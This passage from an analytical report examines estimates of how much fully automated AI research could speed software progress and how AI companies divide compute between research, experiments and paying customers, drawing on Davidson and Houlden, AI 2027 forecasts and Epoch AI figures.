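These figures are for AI progress as a whole, about half of which comes from more compute. Davidson and Houlden therefore double the 5 to get a speed-up of 10 for software progress alone. Strictly, it should be 9, because growing compute would still contribute only half of the normal rate of progress. The correction is small for the average, but the first researcher's 1.5 becomes 2 instead of 3.

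The interviewers also asked about particular sources of improvement, such as eliminating bugs, designing better experiments, running smaller ones and sharing resources better among teams. Multiplying each researcher's answers together and taking the geometric mean across researchers gives 14, which Davidson and Houlden double to 28. This higher figure deserves less weight, because most of the answers estimated the time saved on only the experimental part of a project. It also depends heavily on the third researcher, who had put the overall gain at 20 but gave four specific estimates whose low ends multiply to 400. In a sample of five, replacing 20 with 400 raises the geometric mean by a factor of 1.8.

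Even the direct answers come from a small and probably unrepresentative group. The interviewers found the five through their own professional networks and consider them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Most of the five named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, but they disagreed about the extent to which better thinking could overcome it. One thought choosing experiments nearly perfectly would be little better than what competent researchers already do, while another expected large gains from always choosing experiments as valuable as today's best ones.

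Another estimate is based on how researchers would cope with less compute. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) report an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that a tenfold cut in compute would reduce their pace to 60% of normal. Because safety research often needs fewer chips than frontier work, Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% of normal, a 60% slowdown. Davidson and Houlden describe the adjusted figure as "40% slower progress", but the estimate they take from it is based on the 60% slowdown.

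Researchers who think 30 times as fast, but share the same chips, have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that each hour would then be 22% as productive, so the company would go 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times as fast. They guess that having 30 times as many researchers would multiply this by 3, for a total of 21. If they had kept the polled researchers' original answer, the same reasoning would have given about 42, so their adjustment to that answer halved the result.

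The poll also allows a rough check of the symmetry premise. If a laboratory's staff thought a tenth as fast, they would have ten times as much compute per hour of thinking. The six researchers' median answer was that this would make each hour 1.18 times as productive, so the laboratory would be about 8.5 times slower. If its staff thought ten times as fast, each hour would be 60% as productive, and the laboratory would be 6 times faster, or 4 times with the adjusted figure. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the same changes would make it 5.5 times slower or 1.8 times faster. The answers thus suggest some asymmetry, but less than strong bottlenecks would produce. This evidence is inconclusive, because the poll covered only six safety researchers, who were guessing about their own work and not a whole company's.

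### Adding up the savings

Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried to list what abundant AI labour would improve. They began with a superhuman coder, an AI that can code experiments as well as a company's best engineer and 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 copies per researcher using 5% of its compute, but people still choose the experiments. A superhuman AI researcher, equally fast and numerous, also chooses the experiments.

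| Effect on research | Superhuman coder | Further effect of superhuman researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most urgent project | 1.5× to 3× | 1.5× to 3× |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2× to 2× | 1.5× to 3× |
| Preventing bugs and stopping failures early | 1.2× to 2× | 1.5× to 3× |
| Learning more from each experiment | 1.1× to 1.5× | 1.1× to 1.5× |
| Choosing better experiments through more thinking | not included | 2× to 8× |
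| Choosing better experiments through greater skill | not included | 1.5× to 5× |
| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8× to 1× | 0.3× to 1× |

To explain the first row, suppose a company's most important team has 20% of the chips. Giving it all of them today might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would often sit idle while people wrote code. With almost instant coding, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished, so having all the chips might make it five times as fast.

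The estimates for the superhuman coder combine to a speed-up of 5.8 times, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5. Multiplying this by the further effects of the superhuman researcher gave them 417. They thought 417 was too high and did not use it, although Davidson and Houlden list it among their estimates. The result also made Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that their 5 was too high.

Multiplying the rows probably overstates the total because the methods in them save some of the same compute. If a researcher cancels a bad experiment before it starts, there is no compute left to save by making it smaller or stopping it early. Each range is also a guess, and multiplying seven guesses compounds their errors. If every estimate is 1.5 times too high, the product is about 17 times too high.

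For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25 instead, based on two other calculations. In the first, they multiplied the 21 above by 2.5 because every copy is as good as the best human researcher, then roughly halved the result because the copies lack diversity, which gave 26. In the second, they doubled the average of 5 from the five interviews to get software progress, then multiplied by the same 2.5, which gave about 24 once they included the uncertainty. They found the agreement surprising, but both calculations use the 2.5, which comes from their survey of eight researchers, and the second also uses the interviews that gave Davidson and Houlden their 10 and 28. Several of the published estimates therefore depend on the opinions of fewer than twenty people.

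The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since rebuilt its model. The new version, *AI Futures Model* (2025), includes experiment compute as an input to software progress, which the group's earlier forecast of when AI would automate coding left out. It also predicts much smaller gains before coding is fully automated, and a slower median takeoff afterwards. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that in the new model even unlimited coding labour would make software research only about 15 times as fast. Further gains would have to come mainly from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

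In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training run that a company needs before it can use new algorithms, which made takeoff somewhat slower again. It also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping software research at the start of *AI 2027*. The update gives coding speed-ups of 20 and 32 for the point when AI can replace all of a company's programmers. These don't replace the earlier figures of 5 and 25, which are for software progress as a whole.

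### Why Davidson and Houlden chose 2 to 32

Davidson and Houlden had to turn estimates like these into a single range for their simulations. The main candidates differ in what they assume:

| Method | AI workforce | Faster software progress | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies | 50 times as many researchers, all top-level, 50 times as fast | about 20× | Intuition about a company with less labour |
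| Interviews, overall question | 30 copies per person, 30 times as fast | 10× | Five researchers |
| Interviews, source by source | same | 28× | The same five researchers |
| Less compute per hour of thinking | same | 21× | Poll of six researchers, adjusted by the forecasters |
| Research formula | same | 15× | Assumed exponents |
| List of savings | superhuman coder | 5× | The forecasters' guesses |

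The four estimates for 30 copies per person have a geometric mean of about 17. Davidson and Houlden deliberately went lower, choosing a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32. Their distribution is log-uniform, so the speed-up has a one-in-four chance of falling in each of the ranges 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16 and 16 to 32. It has only about a 23% chance of exceeding 17.

They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting capability improvements as equivalent to extra copies. The first doubling would take about six and a half weeks with a speed-up of 2, eleven days with a speed-up of 8, and about three days with a speed-up of 32.

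The range excludes some serious views at both ends. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, the speed-up would be slightly less than 2. The third interviewee's 20-fold gain in overall progress implies a speed-up of about 40 for software.

Davidson and Houlden are cautious mainly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy gains. If full automation can make software research 30 times as fast, they suggest, earlier systems may already have made it 10 times as fast. A company that then fully automates this research would see only a threefold jump. The earlier systems would also have found many of the simpler improvements, leaving harder ones for their successors.

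Lifland has acknowledged that the original *AI 2027* model of the years before full automation left out this second effect. It assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software progress would stay twice as fast. He told AXRP that an AI that made research a million times faster would achieve a great deal with today's algorithms but very little if algorithms were already close to perfect. Davidson and Houlden's range measures how much faster progress is than it was in 2020–24, which can therefore be quite different from how much faster AI works than people at the same date.

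Suppose AI researchers make progress 15 times as fast as people would with the same algorithms and chips. If improvements have become twice as hard to find by then, software progress will be only 7.5 times as fast as before, close to Davidson and Houlden's median. At their median values, the same research effort produces progress half as fast once software has doubled four times, which takes only a year at the recent pace. Companies have also been adding researchers and chips, which offsets some of this slowdown, so the right reduction could be less than half. It could also be more than half if AI has already sped up research for several years before taking it over completely.

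## Putting most AI workers on AI research

Most estimates of the first speed-up assume that a company runs 30 or 50 copies for every researcher it employs now. Whether it can depends on how many copies its chips can run in total and on its research share, the fraction of its AI labour that it assigns to AI research. A company that runs 5 million copies and assigns 100,000 of them to AI research has a research share of 2%. The other 4.9 million do work such as writing software for customers and answering their questions.

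Only a tiny share of human workers do AI research. *Counting AGIs* credits recent progress in AI to between thousands and tens of thousands of researchers. Even 35,000 would be only one in 100,000 of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. That share can't rise quickly, because newcomers may need years before they can contribute to the most advanced work, as Davidson notes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In the meantime, companies mostly compete for the same people, which does little to increase the number of researchers. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentions reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure researchers from its rivals.

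### Moving copies from one job to another

A company can move copies of a model to a different job without retraining them. The same weights can write accounting software for a customer and then debug a training run, once the company gives the copy different instructions, files and tools. The chips that trained the model can also start running copies of it when the training ends. Davidson's argument relies on this, since he assumes that a company that invents human-level AI won't have to wait for specialised new chips to run it.

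Chips can be reassigned quickly from one research project to another. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to higher-security environments because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total allocated to training and experiments fell by only about 2%. But those chips were already being used for research, and moving chips away from customers is harder for several reasons.

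One obstacle is that somebody else may control the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A developer that rents chips on a long-term contract can usually decide what to run on them. But cloud companies also sell the developers' models to their own customers, and a developer may be unable to switch the chips that run this service over to research. Epoch AI estimates that these chips equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. A developer that has promised its own customers a certain speed or capacity also has to keep enough chips to provide it.

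The chips may not suit the new work either. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and engineers often have to adapt software written for one kind before it runs well on another. AI researchers that read long programs and experiment logs also need much more memory per copy than a chatbot answering short questions, so a group of chips that serves a hundred customers might run far fewer researchers. Each copy needs only a small group of chips, so connections between chips matter less for running researchers. But a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast links, and chips that serve customers may be spread over many sites. A company may therefore find it easier to use these chips to run AI researchers than to run large experiments.

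For now, copies also need people to direct them. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that by June 2026, the top 1% of the company's users regularly ran several agents at once to get more than 60 hours of agent work done in a day. Even at 60 hours per person, 10 million copies working eight-hour days would need 1.3 million people to direct them. Moving millions of copies to research therefore makes sense only once copies can direct each other.

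### Davidson's arithmetic

In a footnote to his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimated how much putting most AI workers on AI research might speed up software progress. He assumed that software takes about two years to double with about 20,000 skilled workers, and that after the invention of human-level AI it may be possible to run about 10 million equally skilled AI systems. He then divided 10 million by 10,000 instead of 20,000, and concluded that software would double 1,000 times as fast, in less than a day. Dividing by 20,000 gives a speedup of 500 times and a doubling time of about a day and a half.

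The slip matters much less than the assumption that 500 times as many workers make 500 times as much progress. Davidson was describing an extreme case, in which AI goes from doing less than a fifth of software research to doing all of it within days, and a shortage of compute doesn't hold it back. He put the chance of a substantial jump in AI progress around the human level at only about 6%. Even in the extreme case, the usual diminishing returns from adding parallel workers would apply.

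The table shows its effect. Davidson and Houlden's parallel exponent (λ) of 0.6 and labour exponent (α) of 0.5 multiply to 0.3, and their simulations use values from 0.15 to 0.6.

| Combined exponent, λα | Progress with 500 times as many workers | Time for a two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 500× | 1.5 days |
| 0.6 | 42× | 2.5 weeks |
| 0.3 | 6.5× | 3.7 months |
| 0.15 | 2.5× | 9.4 months |

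The second row is closest to the case in the footnote, because a λ of 0.6 with no compute bottleneck also gives a combined exponent of 0.6. The doubling then takes weeks instead of a day. With an exponent of 0.3, correcting the slip makes little difference, since 1,000 times as many workers would make progress 7.9 times as fast and 500 times as many would make it 6.5 times as fast.

The footnote also assumes that the next doubling takes no more work than a doubling did in 2023. Elsewhere in the report, Davidson writes that in his model, the first doubling after full automation normally takes more than 100 times as much work as one did when he wrote the report. By that measure, 10 million workers would need about five months even with no parallel penalty. But the multiple comes from forecasts in which full automation was typically decades away, and researchers had used up many of the easier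 improvements by then. If full automation comes sooner, more of those improvements will be left.

The result also depends on which workers the copies replace. Davidson told Transformer that the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations might be only in the "double digits". If there are 50 of them, and 10 million copies can do what they do, that workforce grows 200,000-fold, and with an exponent of 0.3, progress becomes about 39 times as fast. Researchers haven't tested the exponent on anything close to that large an increase, but the calculation shows how much more putting the copies on AI research would achieve if they matched the best researchers and not just competent programmers.

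### How many AI workers a developer could run

Davidson's 10 million was a guess about a future system. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated the number for existing chips and models at about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

It started from an estimate that OpenAI used the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips, or 44% of its compute, to run models. It combined this with usage figures to estimate that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a model got as much done per token as a person, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of 80 million workers. On METR's software tasks, however, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which implies the equivalent of between 2.4 million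 and 24 million workers. The estimate of 7 million combines the two methods.

The estimate of 7 million applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. It is more useful as a measure of how much work the chips could support if a model able to do AI research needed about as many tokens as GPT-5 per hour of human work. The estimate would be lower for a model that reasons for much longer.

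OpenAI has added many chips since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about half of its compute that year went to running models. If the number of AI workers grew in proportion to those chips, it would have reached about 13 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of an AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Those copies would do as much thinking per hour as 50 million people, while 35% of the compute went to experiments.

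Very few of these potential workers do AI research so far. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* said that OpenAI envisioned hundreds of thousands of automated research interns within about nine months. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even if that organisation had 10,000 people, roughly the number Epoch AI thinks all the frontier developers employed together in 2025, this would be only 31,000 agents, or about 0.2% of the 13 million. Research's share of compute is probably higher, since researchers tend to use the largest models, but it could still increase a lot.

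If OpenAI had a model that could do the whole job, and put 7 million human-equivalents on research in place of those 10,000 employees, research labour would rise 700-fold. With an exponent of 0.3, progress would be about 7 times as fast, so training efficiency would double in 19 days instead of 4.5 months. Epoch AI's interval for the number of workers spans a factor of 750, but the resulting speed-ups range only from 3 to 22 times, a factor of about seven. The 7 million would run on chips that now serve customers, so they would not take any away from experiments.

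The company could also run a thirtieth as many copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. If the extra speed didn't reduce the total amount of thinking, progress would be about 14 times as fast instead of 7.

*Counting AGIs* suggests that AI workers would substantially accelerate progress once there were as many of them as human researchers. That seems too optimistic if the AI workers think at human speed, because doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 23% faster with an exponent of 0.3.

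### A gain that a company can make only once

Research labour equals total AI labour multiplied by the research share, and the share can't exceed 100%. If a company starts at 2%, it can raise its research labour at most 50-fold this way:

| Research share | Research labour | Rate of progress with an exponent of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1× | 1× |
| 10% | 5× | 1.6× |
| 50% | 25× | 2.6× |
| 100% | 50× | 3.2× |

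Raising the share of AI workers on AI research from 2% to 50% makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Moving all the remaining workers to research would make it only another 1.2 times as fast. The company keeps the faster pace while it keeps the higher share, but it can't repeat the increase. If it doubled the share every month, it would reach 100% in less than six months. Any later growth in research labour would have to come from more chips or from software that gets more work out of them.

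Moving compute into experiments offers a much smaller gain. At OpenAI, research and training already had about half of the compute in 2025, so moving the rest there could at most double their share. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, doubling experiment compute makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. AI labour has more room to grow because so little of it does research now. But a company can't make both gains in full, because each chip it takes from customers can run either AI researchers or experiments.

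A company could also increase its total AI labour by renting chips from others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* argues that most AI compute is probably used outside the frontier labs. If OpenAI somehow gained control of all the chips that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025, it would have 3.5 times as many, which by the same calculation would make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The number of existing chips limits this gain too, until manufacturers make more.

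### Why doublings shorten by less than half

Davidson used a simple model to ask whether AI systems that improve themselves could suddenly start improving much faster. Suppose AI systems do all the software research on a fixed number of chips, and take 8 weeks to double their output. After that, they do twice as much work per week. If the next doubling takes the same amount of work, they finish it in 4 weeks. But the easiest improvements usually come first, so the next doubling probably takes more work. If it takes 30% more, they need 5.2 weeks.

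As long as improvements get harder to find, each doubling takes more than half as long as the one before. The parallel penalty slows the process further. If doubling the number of workers makes research only 23% faster, the second doubling takes 6.5 weeks even if it needs no more work than the first.

Davidson would call takeoff fast if, for example, a doubling took a tenth as long as the previous one. In his model, this can't happen when AI systems only improve their own software, although many successively shorter doublings could still add up to very rapid progress. The model doesn't cover the change from human to AI researchers. If output took a year to double just before full automation and a week just after it, the doubling time would fall 52-fold in one step.

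He allows an exception for inputs that grow quickly after full automation, such as data or the share of compute used for AI research. If that share doubles each time AI output doubles, research labour quadruples each time. The table shows the first four doublings and leaves out any increase in difficulty.

| | Fixed research share | Research share doubles each time |
|---|---|---|
| No parallel penalty | 8, 4, 2 and 1 weeks | 8 weeks, 2 weeks, 3.5 days and 21 hours |
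| Exponent of 0.3 | 8, 6.5, 5.3 and 4.3 weeks | 8, 5.3, 3.5 and 2.3 weeks |

The exception matters a lot if extra workers are fully useful, and much less if they get in each other's way. In both cases it soon ends, because a share that starts at 2% reaches 64% after five doublings and cannot double a sixth time. After that, the limit of less than half applies again.

### Why a company might wait to move its copies

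Davidson doubted that the exception would matter much unless the change to human-level AI was rapid. He expected that if the change took decades, developers would already be using AI heavily in their research, and he asked why they would wait until just after full automation to reassign their compute.

One answer is that extra copies may not add much until AI can do the whole job. If people still have to do 10% of the work on a research project, then by Amdahl's law ten copies per person would make the project 5.3 times as fast, and a thousand copies per person would make it 9.9 times as fast, even if the copies never duplicated each other's work. A hundredfold increase in copies would less than double the project's speed, so a company would have good reason to leave the extra copies with paying customers. Once AI could do the last 10%, the same increase could make the project up to a hundred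 times as fast, or four times as fast with an exponent of 0.3. The company might then quickly raise the share of copies it puts on research, even though its AI had improved gradually.

AI might also cross that threshold suddenly. A training run can take months, and the finished model may be much better at research than the one it replaces. If only the new model can manage a project, the company had no earlier chance to reassign its copies to research. How many it would then reassign depends largely on what it could earn by leaving them with customers.

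OpenAI's figures partly support Davidson's expectation that companies would start early. Before June 2026, its research organisation used less agent time than human working time. By mid-August it used 3.1 times as much, while people still set research priorities and chose which ideas to pursue. But OpenAI was running perhaps tens of thousands of agents and had enough chips for millions, so most of the possible increase was still to come.

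## How the division between research and paid work would be decided

A developer can use its chips to run AI researchers, run experiments, train its next model or serve paying customers. To get the most value from a fixed number of chips, it should move them between these uses until one more chip would be worth the same in each. Suppose one more chip would earn $2,000 a month from customers, or produce progress worth $3,000 a month if it ran experiments. The developer gains $1,000 a month by moving a chip from customers to experiments. The next move gains less, because the researchers have already run their most promising experiments and the developer has turned away the customers who paid least. The developer should stop when another move would gain nothing.

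The rule depends on the return from the last chip assigned to each use rather than the average return, so a company can earn several times what it spends on serving customers and still be right to put most of its chips into research.

### AI researchers or experiments

Davidson and Houlden's formula shows how the rule would divide chips within research. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, running 1% more copies speeds up software progress by 0.3%, and 1% more experiment compute speeds it up by 0.5%. The last chip is therefore worth the same in both uses when

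0.3 / (chips running AI researchers) = 0.5 / (chips running experiments)

AI researchers then get 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of these chips, and experiments get the other 62.5%. A company loses little if it misses this target by a moderate amount:

| Share of research chips that run AI researchers | Software progress relative to the best split |
|---|---|
| 1% | 42% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 20% | 94% |
| 37.5% | 100% |
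| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 52% |

Greenblatt and Lifland's automated company runs its copies on about 2 million of its 10 million chips, or a fifth. By this formula, its progress is only 6% slower than it would be with the best split. A fifth also fits their own assumption that λ falls to about 0.3 in a workforce of that size, which makes the best share 0.15/0.65, or 23%. AI 2027 forecasts a similar share for researchers at a leading company, between 12% and 22%. Another 20% of the company's compute would generate synthetic training data, leaving less than half for training runs and customers.

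All these splits assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, which keeps the researchers' share the same however little compute they need. If σ is 0.5, their share falls as they need less compute, because labour soon stops being the scarce input. Suppose the research chips, if they did nothing else, could run 100 times as much labour as the company had before automation. If both inputs were weighted equally and the parallel penalty were left out, the best split would give AI researchers an eleventh of the chips, compared with half if σ were 1.

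### What a day's lead is worth

Dividing chips between research and customers is harder, because the company has to put a price on progress. Let *v* be the value of 1% faster software progress relative to 1% more revenue over the same period. If revenue grows in proportion to the chips that serve customers, the rule divides chips among AI researchers, experiments and customers in the ratio

0.3*v* : 0.5*v* : 1

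This leaves out the final training run for each model. Making 1% more progress over a year puts the company 3.65 days ahead, and 1% of a year's revenue is 3.65 days' worth, so a one-day lead is worth *v* days' revenue.

| Value of a one-day lead | AI researchers | Experiments | Customers | Research share of AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 days' revenue | 7% | 12% | 81% | 8% |
| 1 day's revenue | 17% | 28% | 56% | 23% |
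| 3 days' revenue | 26% | 44% | 29% | 47% |
| 10 days' revenue | 33% | 56% | 11% | 75% |

Even a company that values a one-day lead at ten days' revenue would use a quarter of its AI labour to serve customers. To put 95% on research, it would have to value a one-day lead at about 63 days' revenue. It might put somewhat more labour into research than the table suggests, because it could drop its least profitable customers first and lose less revenue than the calculation assumes. Still, a forecast in which nearly every copy does research is plausible only if leads are extremely valuable or somebody makes the decision for reasons other than profit.

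### Why a company might put research first

A better model can raise all of a company's later income. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a month, uses half its chips for research and is 12 months away from a better model. If it moves half of its customers' chips to research, it has 1.5 times as much research compute, and by the formula its progress becomes 1.5^0.8, or about 1.4, times as fast. The better model arrives after 8.7 months instead of 12. The company gives up $4.3 billion in revenue while it waits, but gains 3.3 extra months of any revenue the model adds. That gain is larger than the loss if the model raises revenue to more than 2.3 times the old level.

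That is a lot to expect from one model, but AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Better models were only part of the reason for this growth, since the company also spent nearly four times as much on compute.

Davidson argued in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) that a company able to automate its own research might prefer improving its best AI to selling it, because each improvement would speed up the next. Once further research brought smaller gains, the company would have every reason to sell. It might then release AI systems far more capable than people into the economy very suddenly.

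Davidson also expected an AI company to face fewer obstacles when it used AI internally. It can start using a new model on its own code as soon as training ends, with few regulations to satisfy. A hospital that wants to use AI workers, by contrast, has to change its procedures, satisfy regulators and deal with staff who fear for their jobs. Davidson guessed that companies would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%, even if AI able to do the work arrived in about three.

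But he did not expect paid work to stop. Even a company that strongly favoured internal use would probably do some easy jobs for customers to earn money and attract investors, and other companies might specialise in selling AI. He thought there was only about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when systems able to disempower humanity first appeared.

Competition gives companies another reason to favour research. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Companies write a prospectus partly to impress investors and partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so its statements about past spending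 are better evidence than its claims about the future, which deserve some suspicion.

### Why it might keep its customers

Anthropic uses revenue from customers to pay for chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the chips. That is more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Under several of the deals, Anthropic owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips. If it turned away most of its customers to do research, it would soon need outside funding to pay these bills.

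An AI company can use money from investors and lenders to do more research than its present income would pay for. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in October, and its share sale could bring in as much as $100 billion more. Epoch AI thinks a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's growth in compute, because large investors seem willing to lend against its promise of long-term payments, especially when an established supplier takes on part of the risk. But lenders and shareholders expect to get their money back, and losing customers would make them less willing to provide more.

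Rivals can also take those customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing after its earlier growth. He attributes the slowdown largely to customers liking its models less than the competition's. A company that loses customers over quality has a reason to do more research, but if they leave because the service is slow or full, it has a reason to use more chips to serve them.

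Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a broader case for paid work in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to privately funded research. Erdil and Barnett double that to include public research, which brings research's share to about a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from workers having more and better equipment. Americans also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary jobs should add far more to output than automating research.

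A company also captures only part of the value of its research, because others learn from it. For these reasons, Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to earn more from systems that can do ordinary office work than from systems that are brilliant researchers.

They accept that fully automating research alone would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Their estimate of research's past contribution describes an economy in which the number of researchers grew slowly, so it is of little use for predicting what happens when a company can increase its research labour a hundredfold in a month. The estimate also covers all kinds of research, whereas an AI company is choosing how much to spend on improving its own product and can keep at least some of its discoveries secret for a while.

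Their point about timing is harder to dismiss. They argue that a researcher's whole job takes such a wide range of skills that AI able to do it could also do most other jobs. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The example fits AI researchers badly because they work almost entirely on computers, but they too have to manage long projects and coordinate with colleagues. If AI becomes able to do research and most office work at about the same time, customers will want many more copies just when the company would like to move copies to research. The company would then lose more revenue for each copy it moved than it would today.

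### What would tip the balance

The division depends heavily on how long a lead lasts. In the example above, the company gains nothing from finishing its model 3.3 months early if a rival releases an equally good one the next day. Rivals may be able to catch up cheaply, because most research compute goes into finding out what works, and a follower that already knew this could skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese.

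If followers do this, they should spend a larger share on final runs than the leader does. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai hardly does, and three companies are too few to settle the question. A lead could also become much more valuable once AI does the research, if being slightly ahead lets a company pull further ahead.

The time it takes to get new chips matters too. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Tom's Hardware, so today's revenue mostly pays for chips that will arrive in a year or more. If software kept doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months, as it has recently, training would become 6 to 16 times as efficient in that time. If automated research went several times faster than that, much of the efficiency gain could come before the new chips arrived, and a company that expected this would have less reason to sacrifice research for revenue.

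This reason is weaker if a shortage of experiments holds research back. With a low σ, extra AI researchers achieve little, so the company should leave more of its copies with customers. But it may still be right to move some of the chips that serve customers to experiments, where an extra chip would then be very valuable. The more research depends on experiments, the more the company needs both to move chips into experiments now and to earn money for more chips later.

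### How developers divide their compute

AI companies spend most of their compute on research and development, at least where figures are available. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and for three other developers with figures from Tom's Hardware for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Research here includes training.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Compute for users | Research as a share of both |
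|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |

The OpenAI figures come from press reports of documents that it showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. These figures presumably leave out the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. The Chinese companies' figures come from their own share offerings. Anthropic's research figure for 2026 also includes the company's other internal use of Claude, and Tom's Hardware had to estimate how much went to free users.

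OpenAI seems to have since devoted a larger share of its compute to serving users. According to Epoch AI, it expected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, nearly twice as much as the year before, but by then research used only about half of its total compute.

Anthropic, by contrast, increased the share of its compute that went to research, training and internal use, from at least 52% in the first half of 2025 to at least 66% a year later. Over the same period, its revenue for each dollar of compute spent serving customers rose from $1.14 to $6.84. Such a rise could be a reason to give customers more of the chips, particularly as Anthropic's prospectus describes demand as exceeding the available compute. But these figures are averages, and do not show what one more chip would have earned. Anthropic had also made its models cheaper to run, so it could serve more customers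 with the same chips.

If Anthropic was following the rule, its division of compute gives a rough idea of how much it valued a lead. It used about two and a half times as much compute for research as for paying customers. With an exponent of 0.8 on research compute, as in the formula for fully automated research, this implies that Anthropic valued a one-day lead at about three days' revenue. If chips mainly helped by running experiments, the exponent would be 0.5 and the implied value would be nearly five days' revenue. But Anthropic may have misjudged, or had other reasons for its choice.

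The companies do not publish how much of their compute runs AI researchers, which is the most important figure for this question. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource" and does not disclose how it decides the split. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they distribute compute, and that governments collect the figures confidentially, perhaps combining them for the whole industry. If a company moved chips from experiments to running AI researchers, its total spending on research compute would hardly change, so outsiders without these figures could miss a large shift of AI labour towards research.

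### The choice for a whole economy

The choice a company makes for profit also exists for a whole economy. *GATE* (2025), an economic model by Epoch AI, models a single planner who maximizes people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later years. At each moment, the planner divides compute between training better AI and running AI workers. The planner also divides the economy's output among consumption, new chips, research on hardware and software, and other equipment.

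Training determines which tasks AI can do. Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective training compute to do every task as it needs to start doing tasks beyond today's. Each tenfold increase within that range then lets AI take over another quarter of the tasks that people still do. Running more copies gets more of the automated tasks done. The planner can also make a model more capable by letting it use more compute for each task:

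capability = training compute × (increase in running compute per task)^(1/*m*)

where *m* is between 1 and 2. With *m* at 2, a model that uses 100 times as much compute on a task can do what would otherwise require ten times as much training. That saves on training but makes the task 100 times as expensive each time, and it works only over a limited range.

*GATE* assumes that the tasks AI cannot do limit the output of the whole economy. Each additional copy of the current AI model therefore brings less benefit, which gives the planner a reason to keep training better models. Once AI can do every task, further training can only make the work cheaper, so it becomes much less attractive. The best division between research and paid work therefore changes as automation progresses.

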